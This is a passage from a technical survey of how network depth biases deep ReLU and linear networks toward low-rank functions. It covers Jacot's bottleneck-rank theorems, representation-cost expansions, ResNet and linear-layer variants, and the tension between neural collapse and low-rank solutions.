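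The bound for classification is weaker. A classifier's scores can be negative, so a single ReLU neuron cannot pass them on. The stretched network instead carries $\sigma(z)$ and $\sigma(-z)$ in two neurons, and each extra layer is a multiple of the $2\times2$ identity matrix, which has a ratio of $1/\sqrt2$. For a global optimum of the max-margin problem, under similar assumptions, the average ratio is at least

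$$\frac1{\sqrt2}\left(\frac{\sqrt2}{B}\right)^{k/L}\sqrt{\frac{L}{L+1}}\,,$$

which tends to about 0.71. Even in the limit of infinite depth, this allows every layer to have a stable rank of 2.

Both bounds concern global optima, and no general theorem guarantees that gradient flow on a deep ReLU network reaches one.

### Two ranks for a nonlinear function

*Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) studies the representation cost, at large depth, of the function that a network computes. Low-rank weight matrices do not by themselves describe this function. The networks are fully connected, with biases that count toward the norm, and as wide as necessary. They compute continuous piecewise linear functions with finitely many pieces, which Jacot considers on a bounded set of inputs $\Omega$.

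There are two natural ways to extend the rank of a matrix to such a function $f$. The Jacobian rank is the largest rank of its matrix of derivatives $Jf(x)$ over all inputs where the derivatives exist:

$$\operatorname{rank}_J(f)=\max_{x\in\Omega}\operatorname{rank}Jf(x).$$

The bottleneck rank, $\operatorname{rank}_{BN}(f)$, is the smallest $k$ for which $f=h\circ g$, where $g$ maps the input to $k$ numbers, $h$ maps those numbers to the output, and both are piecewise linear.

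The chain rule gives $Jf(x)=Jh(g(x))\,Jg(x)$, a product of two matrices with inner dimension $k$, so the Jacobian rank never exceeds the bottleneck rank. The two ranks are equal for any function that becomes linear after invertible changes of coordinates at the input and output, and both equal the rank of that linear map.

The Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank can differ, however. One example is the function on the plane that keeps the signs of both coordinates and replaces both absolute values with the smaller one, so that $(3,1)$ goes to $(1,1)$ and $(-2,5)$ goes to $(-2,2)$. Within each linear piece the output moves along a single diagonal line, so the Jacobian rank is 1. But the function leaves every point on the two diagonals unchanged. With a bottleneck of one number, $g$ would have to map this cross continuously into a line without sending two points to the same place, which is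 impossible because four arms meet at the centre. The bottleneck rank is therefore 2. Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, gives a simpler example, the identity function on a circle. A circle is locally one-dimensional, so the Jacobian rank is 1 if one differentiates only along the circle, but no continuous map sends the circle into a line without overlaps.

Neither rank can exceed the number of inputs or outputs. For a network with one output, every non-constant function has rank 1 in both senses, so these ranks can't be used to tell which binary classifier is simpler.

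### The cost per layer

Jacot's main theorem is that for every such function,

$$\operatorname{rank}_J(f)\;\le\;\lim_{L\to\infty}\frac{R(f)}{L}\;\le\;\operatorname{rank}_{BN}(f).$$

The upper bound comes from building a cheap network. Write $f=h\circ g$ with the smallest possible inner dimension $k$, and choose fixed networks for $g$ and $h$, of depths $L_g$ and $L_h$. Since $\Omega$ is bounded, a shift can make all outputs of $g$ non-negative, so a ReLU leaves them unchanged. All remaining layers can then go between the two networks as $k\times k$ identity matrices, each with a squared norm of $k$. If the weights of the two fixed networks are $\theta_g$ and $\theta_h$, the total is

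$$R(f)\le\|\theta_g\|^2+\|\theta_h\|^2+k\,(L-L_g-L_h).$$

As $L$ grows, the bound divided by $L$ approaches $k$. An identity layer adds one to the squared norm for each dimension it carries, so it adds the least where the signal has the fewest dimensions. If the two fixed networks have six layers and a squared norm of 60 in total, and $k=2$, the bound on the squared norm per layer is 6.8 at depth 10, 2.48 at depth 100 and 2.05 at depth 1,000.

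For the lower bound, fix an input $x$ where $f$ is differentiable. Each ReLU acts there as multiplication by 0 or 1, and so

$$Jf(x)=W_L D_{L-1}W_{L-1}\cdots D_1W_1,$$

where each $D_l$ is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. This is a linear network with layers $D_lW_l$, and removing rows from $W_l$ cannot increase its norm. The formula for the cost of a linear network with several outputs therefore applies. With $s_i$ for the singular values of $Jf(x)$,

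$$\frac{R(f)}{L}\;\ge\;\sum_i s_i^{\,2/L}.$$

Every non-zero term tends to 1 as $L$ grows, so the sum tends to the rank of $Jf(x)$. Choosing the $x$ where this rank is largest completes the proof.

Jacot conjectures that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank. For the function on the cross, the theorem shows only that the limit is between 1 and 2. Ongie and Parhi state the theorem more cautiously, with a lower and an upper limit, and treat the existence of a single limit as part of the conjecture. They also extend the lower bound to all Lipschitz functions, using a version of the cost that covers limits of networks. It is still open whether the upper bound also extends.

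*On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* shows that this bias can survive skip connections, even though they let a layer be the identity without any penalty. It can survive if the penalty on the residual layers is weaker, by a factor $\lambda$, than on the first and last layers. For small $\lambda$, the network can then keep the total penalty low by giving the first and last layers weights of order $\sqrt\lambda$ and having the residual layers amplify the signal by $1/\lambda$. With residual blocks of two layers each, this amplification adds about $\lambda\log(1/\lambda)$ to the penalty for every dimension that the signal occupies. Divided by $\lambda\log(1/\lambda)$, the minimum penalty at infinite depth again lies between the two ranks as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

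The limit is different if the added layers are linear. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models* (Parkinson, Ongie and Willett, 2023) considers networks with a single ReLU layer and adds linear layers before it. As the number of linear layers grows, the representation cost per layer tends to the index rank, which is the number of input directions the function depends on. The function $|x_1|+|x_2|$ has index rank 2 but bottleneck rank 1, because ReLU layers can compute the sum early and pass that single number through the remaining layers, while linear layers can only discard directions.

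### When the smallest norm gives too low a rank

A bias toward low rank helps only if the true function has low rank, and ReLU networks can learn a function whose rank is too low. Any finite training set has an exact fit of bottleneck rank 1. Such a fit can project the inputs onto a line in a direction that keeps them distinct, then map the line to a curve through the targets in the corresponding order. Linear networks do not have this problem, since a matrix whose rank is too low cannot fit the data.

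Jacot considers global minimisers of the mean squared error plus the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{L}\|\theta\|^2$. By the identity-layer construction, a rank-one fit costs at most $L+C_N$, where $C_N$ depends on the $N$ training examples, and the minimiser can cost no more. The lower bound on $R(f)/L$ then limits the second singular value of its Jacobian, at every input, to

$$s_2\le\left(\frac{1+C_N/L}{2}\right)^{L/2}.$$

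For $C_N=20$ this is 0.003 at depth 40 and about $10^{-11}$ at depth 100, so at very large depth the learned function is almost rank one whatever the true function is. Jacot also proves that some hidden layer is almost one-dimensional. On any set of inputs with differing outputs, the ratio of the second singular value of that layer's activations to the first is at most of order $L^{-1/4}$.

More data pushes this danger to greater depth. Suppose $f=h\circ g$ fits the data with a bottleneck of one number, and that $\Omega$ contains the straight segments between the training inputs. Sort the training inputs by the value of $g$ and walk in a straight line from the first to the last. On the way $g$ passes through every value in between, so $f$ passes through every target. The image of this walk is therefore at least as long as the shortest path through all the targets, the length that the travelling-salesman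 problem asks for. The walk itself is no longer than the greatest distance $D$ between two training inputs. If $T$ is the length of the shortest path, $f$ must somewhere have a slope of at least $T/D$, and the lower bound gives

$$R(f)\ge L\left(\frac{T}{D}\right)^{2/L}.$$

When the targets fill a $k$-dimensional region, $T$ grows like $N^{1-1/k}$.

The identity function on the unit square, for example, has rank 2, and a network of identity matrices represents it with a squared parameter norm of exactly $2L$. If the training inputs form a square grid, the shortest path through the targets is at least $N-1$ grid steps long. The table gives the greatest depth at which the inequality proves that every rank-one fit requires a larger norm than the identity.

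| Training points | Slope of a rank-one fit is somewhere at least | Rank-one fits cost more up to depth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 71 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 708 | 18 |
| 100,000,000 | 7,072 | 25 |

The real threshold may be much higher, because the inequality leaves out most of the parameter norm that a rank-one fit needs. But the guaranteed depth grows only like the logarithm of the number of examples. Jacot's general condition has the same form, with the number of examples exponential in $L$.

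The true function has a representation cost of at most $kL+C$, where $k$ is its bottleneck rank and $C$ does not depend on the number of examples. With enough data, there is therefore a range of depths where the minimiser's cost is at most about $k$ per layer and its rank is not one. Jacot expects networks in this range to recover the true rank, but the proof does not exclude ranks between 1 and $k$. A network that is too shallow may learn too high a rank, because the complexity of $g$ and $h$ still makes up much of the cost at small depth. Kernel regression with a rotation-invariant kernel also gives too high a rank. If every coordinate of the targets contains noise and there are enough examples, its solution almost surely has the highest Jacobian rank that the input and output dimensions allow.

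### Ranks in trained networks

Jacot tested these predictions on networks trained with Adam and weight decay, which need not reach a global minimum. The main experiment trained a network of depth 13 and width 100 on 500 examples, each with 50 inputs and 50 outputs. In the middle layers, the activations had about four large singular values and the ReLUs hardly changed the signal, as expected if those layers approximate the identity. Jacot gives the true rank as 4, but the appendix describes targets computed from five hidden coordinates, so it is unclear whether the match was exact.

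The squared parameter norm ended at about 6 per layer. The lower bound on this norm holds for any weights, even if they are not a minimum, so the learned function's Jacobian has at most about six singular values of 1 or more at any input.

Jacot never saw gradient descent underestimate the rank while fitting the data, even in very deep networks. In the 2023 experiments on a rank-2 task, the learned rank fell as depth increased. Beyond depth 25, training failed and all weights went to zero. Gradient descent may fail to find rank-one fits because they need such steep slopes that they lie in very narrow minima, which it tends to avoid at ordinary step sizes. If so, the extreme-depth theorem describes minimisers that training rarely finds.

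Recovering the right rank helps autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input, remove noise. Suppose the data lie on a $k$-dimensional surface and the network has learned a function of rank $k$ that leaves each point on the surface unchanged. Near a typical data point, the function is linear and preserves the $k$ directions along the surface. Because its rank is $k$, its outputs can vary only in those directions, so it projects nearby noisy points onto the surface. Jacot observed this in a deep autoencoder that returned clean digits from noisy MNIST images, although it had not trained on noisy ones. On data along a curve in the plane, a deep network moved random points onto the curve, but a shallow one did not.

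Low rank also affects the shape of class boundaries. A classifier with bottleneck rank 1 first maps all inputs onto a line, where at most two classes can meet at any point, so no point in the input space can border three classes. Jacot trained networks on four S-shaped classes side by side in the plane. Three classes met at some points in the depth-2 network, but at none in the depth-9 network. The boundaries looked much the same with and without weight decay, which fits the idea that the cross-entropy loss favours small norm on its own. However, the experiment used only one two-dimensional dataset.

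## 2023 to 2026: finite depth, bottleneck layers and the geometry of small norm

In the limit of infinite depth, the cost per layer of a function lies between its Jacobian rank and its bottleneck rank. Rank alone does not single out a function, though. A rank-one function can run smoothly through the training data or swing wildly between the points, and its rank is 1 either way. In 2023 Jacot worked out what the limit leaves out, by expanding the representation cost in powers of $1/L$:

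$$R(f)=L\,R^{(0)}(f)+R^{(1)}(f)+\frac1L\,R^{(2)}(f)+\dots$$

The first coefficient is the limiting representation cost per layer, which Jacot conjectures to be the bottleneck rank. The second measures how regular the function is.

### The expansion for linear maps

For a linear map $A$ with non-zero singular values $s_i$, the cost is $L\sum_is_i^{2/L}$. Writing $s^{2/L}$ as $e^{(2/L)\log s}$ and expanding the exponential gives

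$$s^{2/L}=1+\frac2L\log s+\frac{2}{L^2}(\log s)^2+\dots$$

Multiplying by $L$ and summing over the singular values,

$$R(A)=L\operatorname{rank}A+2\log\prod_is_i+\frac2L\sum_i(\log s_i)^2+\dots$$

Compare a map with singular values 2 and 0.5 to a rank-one map with the single singular value 4.

| Depth $L$ | Cost of $(2,\,0.5)$ | Cost of $4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 20.2 | 13.2 |

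The singular values of the first map multiply to 1, so its regularity term is zero and its representation cost is about $2L$. The second map has a larger regularity term, but its cost is about $L+2.8$, which grows by one less unit per layer. The second map has the lower cost from depth 4 on.

Two maps can also have the same rank and the same product of singular values. Singular values of 100 and 0.01 multiply to 1, as do 2 and 0.5, so the costs of these two maps differ only in the term of order $1/L$. The costs are 29.1 and 20.2 respectively at depth 10, but 200.8 and 200.0 at depth 100. The preference for the map with singular values 2 and 0.5 weakens with depth but never disappears.

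### Smoothness against dimension

No explicit formula for the cost of a deep ReLU network is known, but the linear formula still gives the lower bound $R(f)\ge L\sum_is_i^{2/L}$, where the $s_i$ are now the singular values of $Jf(x)$ at any input $x$ where the network is differentiable. Since $s^{2/L}\ge1+\tfrac2L\log s$, it follows that

$$R^{(1)}(f)\;\ge\;2\log\prod_{s_i>0}s_i$$

at every $x$ where the Jacobian has rank $R^{(0)}(f)$. For a function of rank one, the product is simply the slope. A slope of 1,000 anywhere forces the regularity term up to at least 13.8, and each further doubling of the slope adds 1.4.

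The regularity term also depends on curvature. For the identity function on a set of inputs where both ranks equal $k$, the term is zero only if the inputs lie in a flat $k$-dimensional subspace and fit, without distortion, into a region where all coordinates are non-negative. Bending a short straight segment into an arc leaves the rank at 1 but makes the regularity term positive.

With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, a deep network therefore approximately minimises

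$$\text{loss}+\lambda L\,R^{(0)}(f)+\lambda R^{(1)}(f).$$

Among functions of one fixed rank, the middle term is constant, so the best function of that rank does not depend on depth. Depth affects only which rank is best. Suppose the best fits of rank 3, 2 and 1 have regularity terms of 10, 20 and 60. Their objective values are then about $3L+10$, $2L+20$ and $L+60$. Rank 3 has the lowest value up to depth 10, rank 2 between depths 10 and 40, and rank 1 beyond that.

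In Jacot's rank-2 experiment, which used $\lambda=0.001$, the learned rank fell in this pattern. This rank, measured as the number of singular values above 0.1 in the middle weight matrix, stayed constant over ranges of depth. Within each range, the squared parameter norm was linear in depth, with slope equal to the learned rank. The weights collapsed to zero beyond about $L=25$, which a small enough weight penalty should in theory prevent.

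Shallower networks often learned too high a rank. Jacot considers this less of a problem than learning too low a rank, because a higher-rank function can approximate the true function as closely as desired, while a lower-rank function can do so only if it is pathological.

In a second experiment, the low rank reflected a rotational symmetry of the task that the network had learned. Jacot trained a network of depth 25 and width 200 to predict how the loss of a small optimisation problem would fall, given only the starting vector. The answer depends almost entirely on two numbers, the vector's position along a certain axis and its distance from that axis. After training, the middle weight matrices had two large singular values, and the network mapped starting vectors that differed only by a rotation around the axis to the same point in the second hidden layer.

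### Bottleneck layers

In the cheap network behind the upper bound on the cost, most layers are $k\times k$ identity matrices. Jacot's bottleneck theorem says that any network of sufficiently small norm looks much like this. Suppose that $\|\theta\|^2\le kL+c$, and that at some input the Jacobian has rank $k$ and its non-zero singular values multiply to $P$. Then there are matrices $U_l$ and $V_l$, each with $k$ orthonormal columns, such that

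$$\sum_{l=1}^L\|W_l-U_lV_l^\top\|_F^2\;\le\;c-2\log P .$$

Each $U_lV_l^\top$ has $k$ singular values equal to 1, and the rest are zero. If $c$ and $P$ stay fixed as depth grows, most layers have a squared distance of order $1/L$ from such a matrix, so $k$ of their singular values lie within order $L^{-1/2}$ of 1 and the others are at most of order $L^{-1/2}$.

The proof multiplies the $k$ largest singular values of each layer. The product of these numbers over all layers is at least $P$, because a ReLU acts on the Jacobian only by multiplying rows by 0 or 1, which cannot enlarge it. Taking logarithms and subtracting from the norm bound leaves

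$$\sum_{l=1}^L\Big(\sum_{i\le k}\big(s_{l,i}^2-1-2\log s_{l,i}\big)+\sum_{i>k}s_{l,i}^2\Big)\le c-2\log P ,$$

where $s_{l,i}$ is the $i$-th singular value of $W_l$. Since $s^2-1-2\log s\ge(s-1)^2$, the theorem follows.

The guarantee is loose at ordinary depths. If the right-hand side is 10, at least half the layers of a network of depth 100 have every singular value within 0.45 of its ideal value. Tightening that to 0.045 requires a depth of 10,000. Jacot's trained networks showed the structure at much smaller depths, around 25. The theorem does not require the weights to be a minimum, but it assumes their norm is small and does not explain how training would make it so.

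Low-rank layers can improve guarantees on test error. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* proves that if the weight matrices of a depth-$L$ network have width $W$ and rank $r$, the number of examples needed grows roughly like $WrL^2$. Counting parameters gives about $W^2L^2$, which is 200 times as many for width 1,000 and rank 5. Both figures grow with the square of the depth, so added depth improves the bound only if it lowers the rank considerably.

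### Why large learning rates matter

Hidden features can be far from $k$-dimensional even when the weight matrices are nearly rank $k$, because a singular value of 0.01 still matters if the activations it multiplies are in the thousands. For linear maps, the term of order $1/L$ prevents activations from growing this way. Jacot hoped the same would hold for ReLU networks but found a simple function whose minimum-norm hidden features diverge as depth increases.

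Small norm is therefore not enough, and Jacot turned to the step size of gradient descent. The argument uses the neural tangent kernel, which records how strongly the outputs react to small changes in the weights. Its trace at an input $x$ is

$$\sum_{l=1}^L\|\alpha_{l-1}(x)\|^2\,\|J_l(x)\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\alpha_{l-1}(x)$ is the vector of activations entering layer $l$ and $J_l(x)$ is the derivative of the output with respect to what layer $l$ produces, before its ReLU. Large activations make the kernel large. With the squared loss, a large kernel at an exact fit means high curvature, and gradient descent with step size $\eta$ cannot settle stably where the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$.

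A step size of order $1/L$ therefore rules out fits whose kernel grows faster than $L$. No network can represent a non-trivial function with a kernel much smaller than order $L$, so training cannot use a much larger step. If the layers are also balanced and the norm is small, the activations stay bounded in most layers, and the hidden features in those layers are $k$-dimensional up to an error of order $L^{-1/2}$.

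The same reasoning puts numbers on why gradient descent avoids rank-one fits to data of higher rank. Let $k^*$ be the true rank and let the rank-one fit have squared norm $L+c$. With $N$ examples, the trace of its kernel is somewhere at least of order

$$L\,e^{-c}\,N^{4-4/k^*}.$$

For $k^*=2$, such a fit needs $c$ to be at least about $\log N$, and near that value the kernel is about $N$ times its normal size. But once $c$ exceeds $2\log N$, the bound no longer implies that the kernel grows with $N$. Jacot also does not prove that gradient descent avoids ranks strictly between 1 and $k^*$.

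### Skip connections

A fully connected network pays for every dimension it passes through a layer, whereas a skip connection passes the signal along for free. Jacot and Kaiser (2024), in *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning*, study leaky ResNets, which lie between the two. The skip connection in these networks shrinks the signal slightly at every layer. In the limit of infinitely many layers, the features $\alpha_p$ at position $p$ between the input ($p=0$) and the output ($p=1$) obey

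$$\frac{d\alpha_p}{dp}=-\tilde L\,\alpha_p+W_p\,\sigma(\alpha_p).$$

The leak $\tilde L$ acts as an effective depth. At $\tilde L=0$ the network is an ordinary ResNet. For large $\tilde L$ it behaves like a deep fully connected network, because the weights must continually restore what the leak removes.

Jacot and Kaiser call the squared norm of the smallest weight matrix that rebuilds the current features the cost of identity. Without biases, and with non-negative features, it equals their dimension. Moving the features from one layer to the next adds a second cost, which corresponds to kinetic energy in mechanics. Along a path of locally smallest norm, a combination of the two stays constant, as energy does for a moving body. For large $\tilde L$ this gives

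$$\text{speed}\approx\tilde L\,\sqrt{\text{cost of identity}-k},$$

where $k$ is the lowest cost of identity along the path. Features with a cost of 21 in a network with $k=5$ would move at speed $4\tilde L$. The network therefore hurries from the input to a low-dimensional representation, changes it slowly over most of its layers, and hurries out again at the end. The rigorous version uses smoothed costs, because the plain ones are often infinite.

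In an experiment with 20 inputs, 20 outputs and a true function that passes through five dimensions, 50-layer networks recovered the five dimensions, though the number recovered can vary by one or two between runs. Jacot and Kaiser also let the layers concentrate near the two ends of the network, where the features change fastest. This lowered test error slightly but consistently.

An ordinary ResNet has no leak, but one without biases is equivalent to a leaky ResNet of effective depth $\tilde L$ if its outputs are $e^{\tilde L}$ times larger. Under the cross-entropy loss the outputs keep growing, so the effective depth grows during training. But if the outputs grow like $\log t$, the effective depth grows only like $\log\log t$, which is 2.6 at $t=10^6$ and 3.3 at $t=10^{12}$.

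*On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* gives an exact cost for linear ResNets with residual blocks of two layers. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of the penalty on the residual blocks relative to that on the first and last layers. At infinite depth, a singular value $s$ costs $s$ if it is at most $\lambda$, and otherwise

$$\lambda\big(1+\log(s/\lambda)\big).$$

Ordinary weight decay penalises all weights equally, so $\lambda=1$. The penalty is then 2.19 for the map with singular values 2 and 0.5, and 2.39 for the rank-one map with singular value 4, so even infinite depth does not give the rank-one map the lower penalty. Its penalty is lower only when $\lambda$ falls below about 0.72.

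### Extra linear layers

Linear layers in front of a single ReLU layer also change the cost at finite depth, as Parkinson and colleagues show. For a network with $L$ weight layers, of which the last produces the output, the cost per layer without biases is the minimum of

$$\frac1L\|a\|^2+\frac{L-1}{L}\sum_is_i(W)^{2/(L-1)}$$

over all two-layer networks with incoming weights $W$ and outgoing weights $a$ that compute the function. The linear layers thus replace the squared norm of $W$ with a penalty that favours low rank.

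One of their examples has three data points: the origin with target 0, and the two unit vectors $(\pm\cos\varphi,\sin\varphi)$ with target 1. A network can fit them with one neuron along each unit vector, or with $|x_1|/\cos\varphi$, which ignores the second input. At $\varphi=20°$ and depth 2, the squared norms are 4.00 for the first fit and 4.26 for the second. Adding one linear layer raises them to 5.62 and 4.96, so the second fit then has the smaller norm.

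With too many linear layers, the minimum-norm fit leaves out directions that matter. Parkinson and colleagues took 32 samples of $\sigma(x_1)-\sigma(x_2)$, a function whose minimum squared weight norm is exactly 2 per layer at every depth. For the best fit that depends on a single direction, the estimated minimum is 287.5 per layer at depth 2. At depth $L$ it is $287.5^{2/L}$ per layer, which falls below the original function's 2 at depth 17.

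In their own training runs, with weight decay and at most nine layers, this never happened. The true functions depended on one, two or five of 20 directions. Networks with linear layers needed fewer examples than two-layer networks to approach the lowest possible test error, and they also did better on inputs outside the training range. Adding ReLU layers instead gave no such benefit on data that depended on one direction, so the result about linear layers does not carry over to ordinary deep ReLU networks.

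### A cost that is not a norm

Ongie and Parhi ask what kind of quantity the cost of a deep ReLU network is. Let $\bar R_L(f)$ be the smallest squared norm per layer, with the biases left out. They extend it to functions that no finite network computes exactly, using the lowest cost of networks that converge to the function. Running two networks side by side and adding their outputs proves that

$$\bar R_L(f+g)\le\bar R_L(f)+\bar R_L(g).$$

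Multiplying a function by $c>0$ multiplies its cost by $c^{2/L}$. The power $\bar R_L^{L/2}$ therefore scales like a norm, but for $L>2$ the inequality above yields only the weakened triangle inequality of a quasi-norm. (Constant functions cost nothing here, so Ongie and Parhi also take account of the function's value at one fixed input.)

The triangle inequality provably fails for this cost when $L>2$, there are at least two inputs and two outputs, and the set of allowed inputs has an interior. The set of functions with cost at most 1 is then not convex. For example, on the plane, the functions $(\sigma(x_1),0)$ and $(0,\sigma(x_2))$ each have cost 1. Where both inputs are positive, their average has a Jacobian with two singular values of $\tfrac12$, so its cost is at least $2\cdot2^{-2/L}$. This bound is 1 at depth 2, 1.26 at depth 3 and 1.74 at depth 10.

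Ongie and Parhi see their result as support for Razin and Cohen's suggestion that norms may not explain implicit regularisation. But the result concerns the penalty that weight decay induces, not the solutions that gradient descent reaches without weight decay. A true norm within constant factors of the quasi-norm may also still exist.

Minimisers exist even without convexity. For $N$ examples and suitable losses, at least one function that minimises the loss plus the penalty is a ReLU network of depth $L$ with at most $N^2$ neurons in each hidden layer.

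Ongie and Parhi also compare the sets of functions with finite cost at different depths. Adding a layer never removes a function from the set, because the network can carry each output $z$ through the new layer as $\sigma(z)$ and $\sigma(-z)$ and subtract them at the end. The new total squared norm is then at most twice the old one plus two for each output. With at least two inputs, the set grows strictly from depth 2 to depth 3, since the pyramid function has finite cost at depth 3 but not at depth 2. It is unknown whether the set keeps growing beyond depth 3, or whether it ever includes every Lipschitz function.

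The lower bound in Jacot's 2022 theorem also holds for the extended cost. If a Lipschitz function $f$ has Jacobian rank $k$, then $\bar R_L(f)\ge k\,b^{2/(kL)}$ for some constant $b>0$, and the right-hand side tends to $k$ as $L\to\infty$. The upper bound also holds for functions with finitely many linear pieces, because the extended cost never exceeds the original one, but it remains open for general Lipschitz functions.

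## 2021 to 2026: whether gradient descent itself finds low-rank solutions as depth grows

Jacot proved that at very large depth, the fit with the smallest parameter norm can have too low a rank, but gradient descent never reached such a fit in Jacot's experiments. To find out what training does, one has to measure the rank of trained networks or find a model simple enough that its training can be followed from start to finish.

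### Rank and depth in experiments

In *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021) first studied untrained networks. They drew 4,096 sets of random weights for networks of 1 to 16 layers, sent 256 random inputs through each, and measured the effective rank of the matrix of similarities between the resulting features. Here, effective rank is the entropy of the normalised singular values, so $m$ equal singular values give $\log m$. Deeper networks had lower effective rank, with or without ReLUs.

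The difference remained after training. On least-squares problems, networks of different depths all reached zero training error, but the deeper ones ended with features of lower effective rank. Linear networks showed the same pattern under SGD, Adam, a second-order method and an evolutionary search. The pattern also appeared when Huh and colleagues drew 100,000 random networks and kept the best, although that network did not fit the data exactly. They conjecture that low-rank features occupy a larger share of parameter space in deeper networks, so most search methods will find them. If so, much of the bias comes from the architecture and would remain under a different optimiser.

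They also found that deep ReLU networks struggled to fit linear functions of high rank. The final training loss rose with the network's depth and the target's rank, and a wide search over training settings did not fix this. It is hard to tell from this result whether depth creates a preference for low rank or makes training fail.

Low rank is evidence of implicit bias only in runs that fit the data, and a larger study suggests that a good part of the low rank seen in deep networks comes from failed training. In *Representations Have Trajectories*, Gowda and Mittal (2026) tracked the rank of every layer through 4,084 training runs, each on 32 examples of a linear function. In 27% of the runs, some layer collapsed to essentially one dimension and stayed there, usually from the first measurement on. Only 0.9% of these runs reached a loss below 0.001. Such collapses were more common in deeper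 networks and rarer in networks with skip connections. In another 26% of runs, the stable rank of the narrowest layer stayed low without a complete collapse, and 41% of these runs reached a loss below 0.001.

Low-rank features can improve accuracy. Huh and colleagues replaced each linear layer of an image classifier with a product of several matrices, which does not let the network represent any new functions. This raised the test accuracy of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-100 from 57.0% to 63.5%. On ImageNet, accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points for the 8-layer AlexNet and 0.4 for an 18-layer ResNet, but fell for networks with 34 or more layers.

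With weight decay, the noise in SGD also pushes toward low rank. *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2024) shows that gradient descent on a deep linear network can get stuck at a local minimum whose rank is too high, while SGD always has some probability of jumping to a lower rank. *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (Galanti, Siegel and colleagues) finds that smaller batches and higher learning rates strengthen the bias toward low-rank weight matrices. Both results involve weight decay, so they don't establish how depth affects rank without it.

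### Neural collapse, with weight decay

For classifiers, neural collapse provides a natural rank to compare with. In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho used this name for a very regular structure that they reported image classifiers develop if training continues long after they fit the data. The last-layer features of all training examples in a class converge to the class mean. Once the overall average is subtracted, the $K$ class means have equal length and are as far apart in angle as possible, with a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$ between each pair. The rows of the last weight matrix line up with these means, and the network predicts the class whose mean is nearest. With ten classes, the angle is 96.4 degrees and the centred means span nine dimensions.

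Most of the theory uses the unconstrained features model, which treats each training example's features as trainable parameters. This assumes that the earlier layers are flexible enough to place each example anywhere in feature space. In the deep version, several weight layers follow these features.

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, analysed the deep model with ReLUs, the squared loss and weight decay on every matrix. They count only the weight matrices after the features. The feature matrix trains like one more weight layer, so their depth is one less than the depth used here. After conversion, their theorem states that collapse is not the global minimum at depth 4 with at least 10 classes, or at depth 5 or more with at least 6. (Their networks have no biases, so collapse there means perpendicular class means, with rank $K$.)

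The proof constructs a better solution. Ten classes can be labelled by the ten pairs of numbers from 1 to 5. In the middle layers, the class labelled $\{1,2\}$ has equal positive entries in coordinates 1 and 2 and zeros elsewhere, and the other classes follow the same pattern, so the ten class means have rank 5. Each neuron before the last ReLU gives weight $-1$ to two of the five coordinates and $+1$ to the other three, so its output is positive only for the three classes whose pairs avoid the two negative coordinates. The ReLU raises the rank from 5 back to 10, which lets the last layer fit all ten labels. Most layers therefore use 5 dimensions instead of 10, and for $K$ classes they use about $\sqrt{2K}$.

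Gradient descent found low-rank solutions in some settings. In the model itself, with ten classes at depth 5, the middle layers ended with ranks between 5 and 8, and the loss was lower than at collapse. Súkeník and colleagues also trained ResNet-20, a small residual image classifier, with five fully connected layers on top and the ordinary form of weight decay. The third of these layers had rank 5 to 7 on MNIST and 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10. These runs used strong weight decay, and on CIFAR-10 the rank did not fall below 10 without it. In the model, weak weight decay or large width often led to collapse, even though solutions with lower loss existed.

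Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, extend the result to the cross-entropy loss and bound the number of non-negligible singular values at the global minima by a constant that does not grow with depth. They argue that neural collapse remains common in practice because it is more prevalent in the loss landscape than other critical configurations.

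### The same model without weight decay

Both of these papers attribute the low rank to the penalty. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) removes the penalty and studies a model with free features followed by linear layers, trained by gradient flow on the cross-entropy loss. This model is equivalent to a deep linear network whose inputs are all perpendicular to each other. The paper also leaves the feature matrix out of its layer count, so its $L$ is again one less than the depth here.

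The margin theorem applies to this model, so training leads toward KKT points of the max-margin problem. Garrod and colleagues cite earlier work showing that at depth 2 collapse is the only optimum of this problem and every other critical point is a saddle. They prove that this changes with depth. If the layers are at least $K$ wide, collapse is no longer the global optimum at depth 3 with at least 6 classes, or at depth 4 or more with at least 4 classes. (In the paper's count, these depths are $L=2$ and $L\ge3$.)

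The better solution for an even number of classes puts them in pairs and gives each pair its own dimension, with one class at each end, so the rank is $K/2$ instead of $K-1$. The Schatten formula for linear networks gives the smallest squared parameter norm that produces given scores. With one example per class and a margin of 1, the score matrix has $K-1$ singular values of 1 under collapse and $K/2$ singular values of 2 under pairing. At depth 5 with ten classes, the squared norm is 45 for collapse and 33 for pairing.

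Collapse is still a local optimum. At collapse, every score difference that must be at least 1 is exactly 1. Most small changes that satisfy these constraints increase the squared norm in proportion to their size. The exceptions, to first order, add the same amount to all the scores of an example. Such a change either increases existing singular values or creates a new one, and a new singular value of size $\varepsilon$ adds about $\varepsilon^{2/L}$ to the squared norm. At depth 3 or more, this far exceeds the reduction of roughly $\varepsilon^2$ that the rest of the change could produce. Gradient flow can therefore converge to collapse even when a solution with a larger margin exists.

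### Ten classes on a circle

Low-rank solutions gain their advantage because repeated multiplication shrinks them less. A matrix with Frobenius norm 1 and $r$ equal singular values stretches each of its $r$ directions by $1/\sqrt r$. If $L$ such matrices are aligned, their product has $r$ singular values of $r^{-L/2}$, and so its Frobenius norm is

$$\sqrt r\cdot r^{-L/2}=r^{-(L-1)/2}.$$

In the paper's count, the exponent on the rank $r$ is $-L/2$. For ten classes, neural collapse has $r=9$ and loses a factor of 3 with each additional layer, while a rank-2 solution loses a factor of about 1.41.

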